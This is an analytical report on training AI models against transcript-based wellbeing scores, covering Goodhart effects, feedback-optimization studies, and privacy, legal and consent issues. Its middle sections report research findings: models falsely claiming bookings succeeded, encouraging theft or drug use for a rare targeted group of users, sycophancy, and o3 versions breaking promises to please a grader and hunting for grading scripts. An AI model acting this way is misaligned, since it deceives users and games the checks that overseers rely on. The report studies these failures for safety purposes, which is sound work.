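Assuming bell curves is fairly optimistic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing high scores helps less than it appears to but doesn't backfire. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large real effects, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers. That could happen here if most versions affected the transcripts slightly and one happened to learn a trick that added ten points to its score.

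### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms for this, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will choose some who can't play well. The choice among twenty versions is another example, and a developer who knows the size of the errors can correct for it by lowering the estimate of the winner's quality.

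Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when optimization pushes the measure beyond the range in which the pattern held. Ordinary users who report a lot of good news are probably doing better than those who don't. But an assistant that gets everyone to list three good things a day produces transcripts unlike any the developer used to check the judge, and in those transcripts the amount of good news may be almost unrelated to how well the person is doing.

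In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers are long. Training a model to write longer answers then makes them longer without making them better. Similarly, people who sleep well complain less about their sleep, but getting people to complain less doesn't help them sleep.

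Adversarial Goodhart requires something that actively games the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described this as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak, and cautioned that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

### When the assistant can change what people want

In these mechanisms, the goal is fixed and the score fails to track it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the goal itself can change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. A judge reading her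 transcripts would correctly report that she is content, but when she made the original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

Carroll and colleagues formalise this by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. One natural objective is to add up how the person rates each moment at the time:

total reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

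Here a₀, a₁, … are the assistant's actions (the full version also includes the state of the world). Each action can change the next θ, so the assistant can score higher by making the person easier to please. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses 100 points the first time, but it turns him into someone who likes them, and each later one gains 100. By the third step, the gains outweigh the initial loss. A monthly transcript score has much the same structure, since it depends on how users see their lives each month.

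Rating everything by the person's original wishes can lock people into goals they would sensibly have outgrown. For example, a therapy user may at first endorse his own unhealthy habits of thought. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards influence people may not want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

Under one of the eight, influence is acceptable only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant at all. This is too strict as a general rule, but a developer could borrow from it by recording what users say they want when they start, and later checking whether they are satisfied because they got it or because they stopped wanting it. Giving up a goal is sometimes wise, so the developer would have to ask users about it.

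### Optimizing for users' approval

Companies have already optimized assistants for simpler signals than life outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. Users gave one to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers then trained versions of a chatbot with no, moderate or heavy weight on these predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

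Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the heavy one. Both versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions at the ends of their replies. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate version and 2.8% with the heavy one. In some conversations, the heavy version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who hadn't tried to leave. Its helpfulness score fell by about 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version.

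The goodbyes are a clear case of causal Goodhart. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye even when no good conversation had come before it.

One of the paper's examples resembles the problem with transcript scores. A user says that the day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. The user may well like that reply but is less likely to explain what is wrong, which would leave a judge with less information.

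Before any of this training, Han and colleagues had checked their predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, and they recommended using it, with other checks, to decide which models to release. Hearts continued to rise when the predictor forecast a rise, but they became a less reliable sign of a good conversation. Similarly, a developer's judge could predict users' statements about their lives almost perfectly while those statements became a less reliable sign of how their lives were going.

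The over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved both training and selection. OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

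OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. That seems right, since the testers' vague unease was better evidence than the A/B results. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data did by itself.

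Claude users' ratings show a similar weakness in approval. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings for conversations with potential for harm, across subjects and for all three kinds of distortion (of beliefs, moral judgments and actions). Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant, but well below average where the text contained signs of distorted actions or moral judgments. Those signs often included regret.

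Users mark the assistant down when they notice that it has led them wrong, but many never notice. The comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so they may have approved of something else in it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which reply people would prefer and is used as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best one. Selecting replies this way did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, which is a better result than raw approval ratings would suggest.

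### Learning which users to mislead

An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings: talking about a personal problem, booking a trip, deciding whether to do something risky and discussing politics.

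In the booking setting, the model's booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In the personal conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the simulated user wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of training.

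Williams and colleagues then changed the simulated users in the personal conversations so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else decent advice. In the main version, the descriptions made these users easy to spot by implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

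If a real assistant did this, the average transcript score would barely change. Suppose the harmful replies made 2% of users sound one point happier on a ten-point scale. The average would rise by 0.02, and the developer would see a small improvement.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable. They concede that the setting about risky decisions was unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model trained with a simple method will find those who do, even if they are rare. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

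### Feedback after the consequences

If people's approval is unreliable because they haven't yet seen what happens, a developer can ask them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products. The customer couldn't see them, so a customer who needed an 8K television, for example, had to rely on what the assistant said.

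The researchers trained one model on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs. They call the second approach hindsight. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. The model trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. As training went on, satisfaction kept rising while the real value of the purchases fell.

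They then tried both models on 200 people. Participants chose products, rated the assistant, learned whether what they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement at a good price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
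| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Liang and colleagues' explanation, which matters for transcript scores, is that people who rate an assistant before they know the outcome are rating a prediction, and the assistant can inflate that prediction. In hindsight training, the outcome comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Even an inaccurate simulation helps, because the assistant can't inflate its result.

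A transcript from three months later isn't independent of the assistant, because the user is still talking to the same assistant, which has had three months to influence how they see things. The outcome can also be harder to check. A buyer can find out whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone the assistant talked into moving cities will never find out what staying would have been like.

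### Models that work for the grader

In these experiments, a model can learn a trick without representing its grader, the process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something closer to adversarial Goodhart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

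A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want. To tell the two apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI further trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

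The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

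Better absorption of the documents by later versions is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because the difference changed comparatively little over training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. The training run was for capabilities and had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The growth was also weaker on some of the coding tests. Still, the results give reason to expect that a capable model trained on a wellbeing judge might come to act on beliefs about the judge, as well as picking up habits that happen to score well.

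None of these studies trained a model on a judge's estimate of how users' lives were going. They used hearts, thumbs, ratings of purchases and scores for completed tasks. The closest practice may be in counselling chatbots. *PRMB* (2026) reports that developers there have begun to use rewards based on empathy and perceived support, but that little work has checked whether such rewards capture the long-term goals of therapy. The case against training on a life-outcome judge therefore rests on analogy, though a fairly close one, because such a judge also reads words that the assistant helped to produce.

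### How well the defenses work

The simplest defense is to keep the score out of training. This removes the strongest pressure, but developers can still select models by the score, and training on another signal can raise it indirectly. Han and colleagues trained their model on hearts, which made it more cheerful. If its users had answered in the same tone, their transcript scores would have risen too, though nobody had trained on those scores.

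A developer can weaken selection by comparing fewer versions. In the earlier calculation, choosing the better of two versions instead of the best of twenty would cut the false gain from 3.3 points to about 1.0, but also the real gain from 0.8 to about 0.25. It is probably better to use the score to make a shortlist, then survey new groups of users to choose among the finalists.

Outcomes collected off the platform, such as answers to an emailed questionnaire, are the strongest check on most of the tricks. A questionnaire gives less protection against changes in what users want, since Alice would report that she is satisfied. Medical or employment records would be a better check on those changes, where the records exist and the user has agreed to their use.

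If a developer trained an assistant on the questionnaire, the assistant could learn to raise users' answers there too, for example by reminding people how far they had come just before the survey arrived, much as some car dealers ask customers for top marks. There would also be very few answers to train on. If a user gets 300 replies in three months and then fills in one form, it is hard to tell from the form which replies helped.

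Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, suggest closing this gap with a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, so that training gets a reward sooner. That would make learning practical, but training would again depend on a model that judges transcripts, and the assistant could learn to raise the predicted outcome without improving the real one, in all the ways described above. The developer would have to keep collecting new outcomes to check whether the predictions were still accurate.

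Delay helps when events correct people's first impressions, as they did for the shoppers, but it can also give an assistant more time to change someone. Carroll and colleagues show that looking further ahead can prevent harmful influence or encourage it. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it because disappointed users lose trust. But the system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories does so only because it looks at least three steps ahead, so no single length of time is safe for every kind of influence.

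Hiding the judge, or changing it often, should help against tricks that exploit one judge's quirks, such as favoring exclamation marks, but not against tricks that influence what users write. In the example where the share of "improving" transcripts rose to 55%, a new judge would read the same solicited good news and would probably agree with the old one. A model may also guess what a hidden judge checks. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied often reasoned about graders, and sometimes searched for the grading scripts. If a model seeks reward, punishing a trick may only teach it what the grader now checks.

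An audit for solicited good news addresses the problem more directly. The auditor records whether the user volunteered each cheerful statement or the assistant asked for it, then compares versions of the assistant using only the volunteered statements. The auditor can also count how often each version asks a follow-up question after bad news, and check whether people who report bad news come back less often than they did before. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes and the missing questions by reading examples and counting. Those tricks would have been hard to specify in advance, so some of the reading has to be open-ended.

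Audits have trouble with harm that is rare or subtle. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. If 2% of users are targeted, a random sample of 200 users would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But a reviewer may not recognise the harm, because gently talking someone out of a trip is much less obvious than encouraging theft.

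What the developer does with the audit also matters. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to divert people from booking instead, which the filter missed. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests. If an audit feeds back into training, the model can learn to satisfy it, so the developer should keep at least one audit out of training.

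### Could a long-term score still be better than a thumbs-up?

These objections apply to any signal, including those companies already use. A developer that refuses to train on a flawed measure of people's lives may go on training on thumbs-up clicks, which are known to reward flattery. Anderson and colleagues make a similar argument and want companies to offer an optional mode aimed at long-term wellbeing, with follow-up questions days or weeks later. Companies would use the answers first for evaluation, and for training only after researchers had validated them. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that such outcomes are too noisy to measure by arguing that developers currently optimize for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits.

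Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a pleasant answer and may be true. But hearing it every week for two months can keep the person from seeing that the other probably isn't interested. Ratings of single replies won't penalise this, but a score covering the whole two months might.

A long-term signal is probably harder to game. An assistant can earn a thumbs-up by sounding right for a minute, but it would have trouble keeping someone reporting for six months that a new business is going well if their bank balance showed otherwise. The shopping experiment supports this, as does the low approval in conversations where Claude users expressed regret. The argument is strongest where people find out clearly and early that they were wrong, as with purchases, job applications and exams, and weakest for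 beliefs and relationships. Claude users who had taken up false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and nothing in the study suggests that they would have changed their minds with more time.

A long-term transcript score would therefore probably be a better target than instant approval for some parts of life, though no experiment has compared the two. Holding back any version whose score falls is safer than releasing whichever version scores highest, because it selects less strongly for a high score. It would still let through some bad versions, such as the brisker assistant in the earlier example, whose users slept worse but mentioned it less.

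## Privacy and consent

To score someone's life over months, the developer must link their conversations from that time and draw conclusions from them. Users who accept that a company stores their chats may still object to it drawing conclusions about their lives.

### What a score adds to stored text

Ruth told the assistant that she had lost her job and was awake at four. The developer already has those words, but if a model judge estimates her PHQ-9 score at 14, the developer also has a record describing her as moderately depressed, which she never said and may not believe. Nobody is likely to come across her remark among millions of conversations, but anyone with access to the scores can list every user above 10. Ruth can't correct the score if she doesn't know it exists. Estimates about money or relationships raise the same problem, and an estimate that a user's marriage is failing is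 also a claim about a spouse who may never have used the product.

Language models can infer many personal facts from ordinary text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight facts about each writer, including age, income and relationship status. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", which drivers make there. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using it cost roughly a hundredth as much as using human readers. Models could still make many of the inferences after anonymization software had processed the text.

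The researchers in that study set the correct answers themselves after reading the same profiles with some extra information, so the 85% measures agreement with careful readers and not with the facts of people's lives. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used better answers for comparison, because 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories and stated their own age, gender and country. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, then had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, guess these details from the rest.

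The model correctly identified 95% of the Indian users and 89% of the men. When it got someone's country or gender right, it usually needed only the first 5% of their messages. But it identified only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistani users and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations show that it made these mistakes because it tended to take technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and an interest in anything modern as a sign of youth. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a wellbeing judge could make similar ones if it filled the gaps in someone's chats with assumptions about people like them.

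An inferred fact can also outlast the situation it came from. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined the same donors' histories and the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about them. A model found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations, although the largest category was details such as age or occupation that people gave when asking about health. ChatGPT saved over 95% of the 7,051 notes after messages in which the user had not asked it to remember anything. Some notes recorded a passing complaint, such as a dry cough, as a lasting trait. Similarly, Ruth's score from March could still describe her as depressed in October.

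### Privacy against validity

The data that would make a transcript score more trustworthy would also do more harm if it leaked. Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited their study of disempowerment to single chats, whereas judging change requires linked histories and outside data. Ruth's two conversations reveal little separately, but together they show when she lost her job, how she slept and roughly when she started the next one. A former colleague might recognise her from those details.

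Chat transcripts can identify people even after names are removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with internet access could identify some participants in Anthropic's research interviews from pseudonymous transcripts. Researchers who collect linked chats and questionnaires should therefore treat the files as identifiable and keep them on secure servers instead of publishing them.

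The conflict is limited, because a validation study needs linked data from only a few thousand people, who can consent to it. A developer has to link everyone's conversations only if it wants to score everyone.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that reports patterns across conversations without showing any of them to an analyst. It works as follows:

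1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts the answers to one of the questions into lists of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
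4. Another model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.

Clio shows the analyst each cluster's description and size, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio put 94% in the right category. An audit of its output for 5,000 real conversations found no clusters containing private data.

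These limits are partly a matter of policy. *Clio* explains that when Anthropic uses the system to find people who break its rules, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A developer could therefore build a similar system to identify unhappy users, and only its own rules would prevent it from doing so.

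### Outside researchers and group rates

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a Stanford lab studied how people work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic then ran the final versions on its own servers, reviewed the results and passed on the cluster descriptions and counts. It could not veto findings for being inconvenient.

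Group summaries have produced some useful early findings. The Stanford lab found that over half of the conversations involved delegating work that affected others or was hard to undo. The Oxford lab found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, although Claude rated both the warmth and the users' mood from the same text.

Nobody could read the conversations to check such ratings, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading answers on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had led the model to wrong answers. The appendix also warns against questions that force an answer. For example, if Claude had to state every user's attitude to running, it might answer that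 someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is done sitting down. A model that must score every user's wellbeing will make the same kind of guess. Clio's published accuracy figures don't show whether such scores are reliable, because they concern the topics of conversations, and Anthropic had not validated judgments of users' emotional state.

A developer could use such a tool to estimate what share of conversations mention bad sleep in March and in May, but not to find out whether the same people had improved or had just stopped chatting. Each study in the pilot had its own random sample, and Anthropic says it would reconsider the privacy risks if it ever supported studies over time. A developer could link each person's conversations inside the secure system, calculate the change in their score, release only the average and delete the rest. Outsiders would then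 learn little about any one person, but the developer would still have judged each person's health.

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio using synthetic medical chats. They argue that the Imperial audit does not rule out such leaks.

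### What differential privacy adds

Clio's safeguards depend on models following instructions, so they come with no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by adding random noise to what a system releases. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it by comparing two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any possible set of results E from a system M:

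Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including Ruth's conversation can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely as without it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether her conversation was included.

The noise added for differential privacy matters little when groups are large. Suppose 6,000 of 100,000 users mention bad sleep and the developer counts each user once. With ε = 1, a standard method would typically change the published count by about one person. That change is negligible for a count of 6,000 but would badly distort a count of three, so the method is poor for studying rare harms.

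Protecting each conversation separately can leave a person with many conversations poorly protected. If Ruth has 40 conversations and each is protected at ε = 0.1, together they could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55, which is hardly any protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) deals with this by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. The system also measures a list of topics fixed in advance, which would make it easier to compare March with May than it is with Clio, whose clusters can change from one run to the next. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and product reviews, so it still needs testing on chats.

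Differential privacy only limits what people can learn from the published results. The developer still holds the conversations and any individual scores, and the guarantee does not affect whether those scores are right.

### The law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An authority published the declarations online, and naming a spouse or partner in one could reveal a person's sexual orientation without stating it.

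In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning in case C-21/23, treating online orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. Neither case involved a chatbot, but under these rulings an estimated depression score attached to a user's account is very likely health data, even if the estimate is wrong. Accepting a general privacy policy would not normally count as explicit consent to the scoring.

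Article 9 less clearly covers scores for loneliness, debt or trouble at work, because it doesn't list them. Zaman and Garimella cite an argument by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt that the GDPR gives people rights over the data a company collects but very little protection against what the company infers. The 2022 ruling weakens that argument for health but not for money or friendship, where the GDPR's general rules apply.

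Truly anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Anthropic used to assess its pilot, set three tests for anonymity. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. A published group rate can pass these tests, but a list of individual scores with the names removed would probably fail. Even when only a group rate is published, the GDPR still applies to the earlier step, in which a model reads an identifiable person's chats and judges their health.

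The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Its rules on emotion recognition therefore don't cover a judge that reads typed messages, though they would cover one that analysed tone of voice. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer could get much the same estimate from the words of a voice chat as from its sound, but only analysing the sound would count as emotion recognition.

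HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not consumer chatbots. Some state laws go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act includes health information that a company infers from other data with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for a service the person asked for, and it is hard to see how scoring a user's mood is necessary for fixing their CV. Washington residents can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't give residents the right to sue, and Connecticut's privacy law covers data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition.

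### When the records change hands

A user who trusts a company with her chats may later find that another company has them. Character.AI, the companion platform, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data will move with the platform, but the company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of people under 18.

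If the company had kept wellbeing scores, the sale could have included them, and a list of lonely or depressed users would be valuable to an advertiser. A developer can reduce this risk by deleting individual scores as soon as it has averaged them. But if it keeps the conversations, a buyer could calculate new scores from them.

### Asking for consent

People can't give informed consent to an inference they don't expect. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short pieces of text, and they did only slightly better than chance. Most people would therefore learn very little from a consent form that mentions "analysing conversations to improve wellbeing". Showing them a sample estimate from their own chats before they decide would be better.

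An opt-in research panel is the best design for checking a transcript score. Members agree to let researchers link their chats to their questionnaire answers, and researchers can still contact them after they stop chatting. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may write differently once they know researchers are studying them.

Donated histories largely avoid the second drawback, since people wrote most of the messages before they heard of the study. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a donor's conversations and $2 for completing a survey. They didn't collect the file with donors' names and contact details, and they promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end. But donors can't consent for the people they write about. A history may contain years of complaints about a brother who doesn't know that researchers are reading about him.

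A third design shows the estimate only to the user. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that did this with inferences from people's ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences. They were mostly curious, rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated.

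About 10% of the inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable, and participants wanted to correct some of these. Another 7% were accurate but still made participants uncomfortable, and some preferred to restrict who could use them. Average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside apps that act on a user's behalf. The participants were few and knew a lot about AI, so the exact figures may not generalise, but the large gap between recipients suggests that consent to one use shouldn't be taken as consent to another.

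If only the user sees the estimate, the developer doesn't learn whether its assistant helps people. The user could choose to correct the estimate and send it to the developer, which would then have a self-report shared with consent. Being told by a machine that you seem isolated may also be upsetting, whether or not it is true.

### Acting on signs of danger

A developer that scores everyone's chats will sometimes find signs that a person is in serious danger. Ignoring those signs seems wrong, but the developer can't help if the system prevents anyone from tracing a result to an account. Most alarms about a rare danger are also false, even when the judge is accurate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in serious danger, and a judge detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people who are in danger and 999 who aren't, so only about one alarm in twelve would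 be correct. The Ash model's false alarm rate for depression was far higher than 1%.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens next. If the assistant asks how the person is and offers a helpline number, reaching 90 people in danger justifies 999 unnecessary messages. If the developer calls the police or a relative, 999 people would get an unwanted and possibly frightening visit. Other users would hear about it and stop telling the assistant when they felt suicidal, which would make them harder to help and the transcripts less informative.

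The reason to act is strongest when someone says plainly that they intend to hurt themselves, and the assistant can respond in that conversation without a monthly score or a linked history. The reason is much weaker when a judge infers a risk from six weeks of cover letters. The GDPR allows companies to process health data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is unable to consent, so this exception is a poor basis for scoring everyone in case someone is in danger.

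In a research panel, the developer can tell people before they join whether anyone will read their answers in time to help, what would prompt a call, and whom the researchers would contact. Members could name that person themselves.
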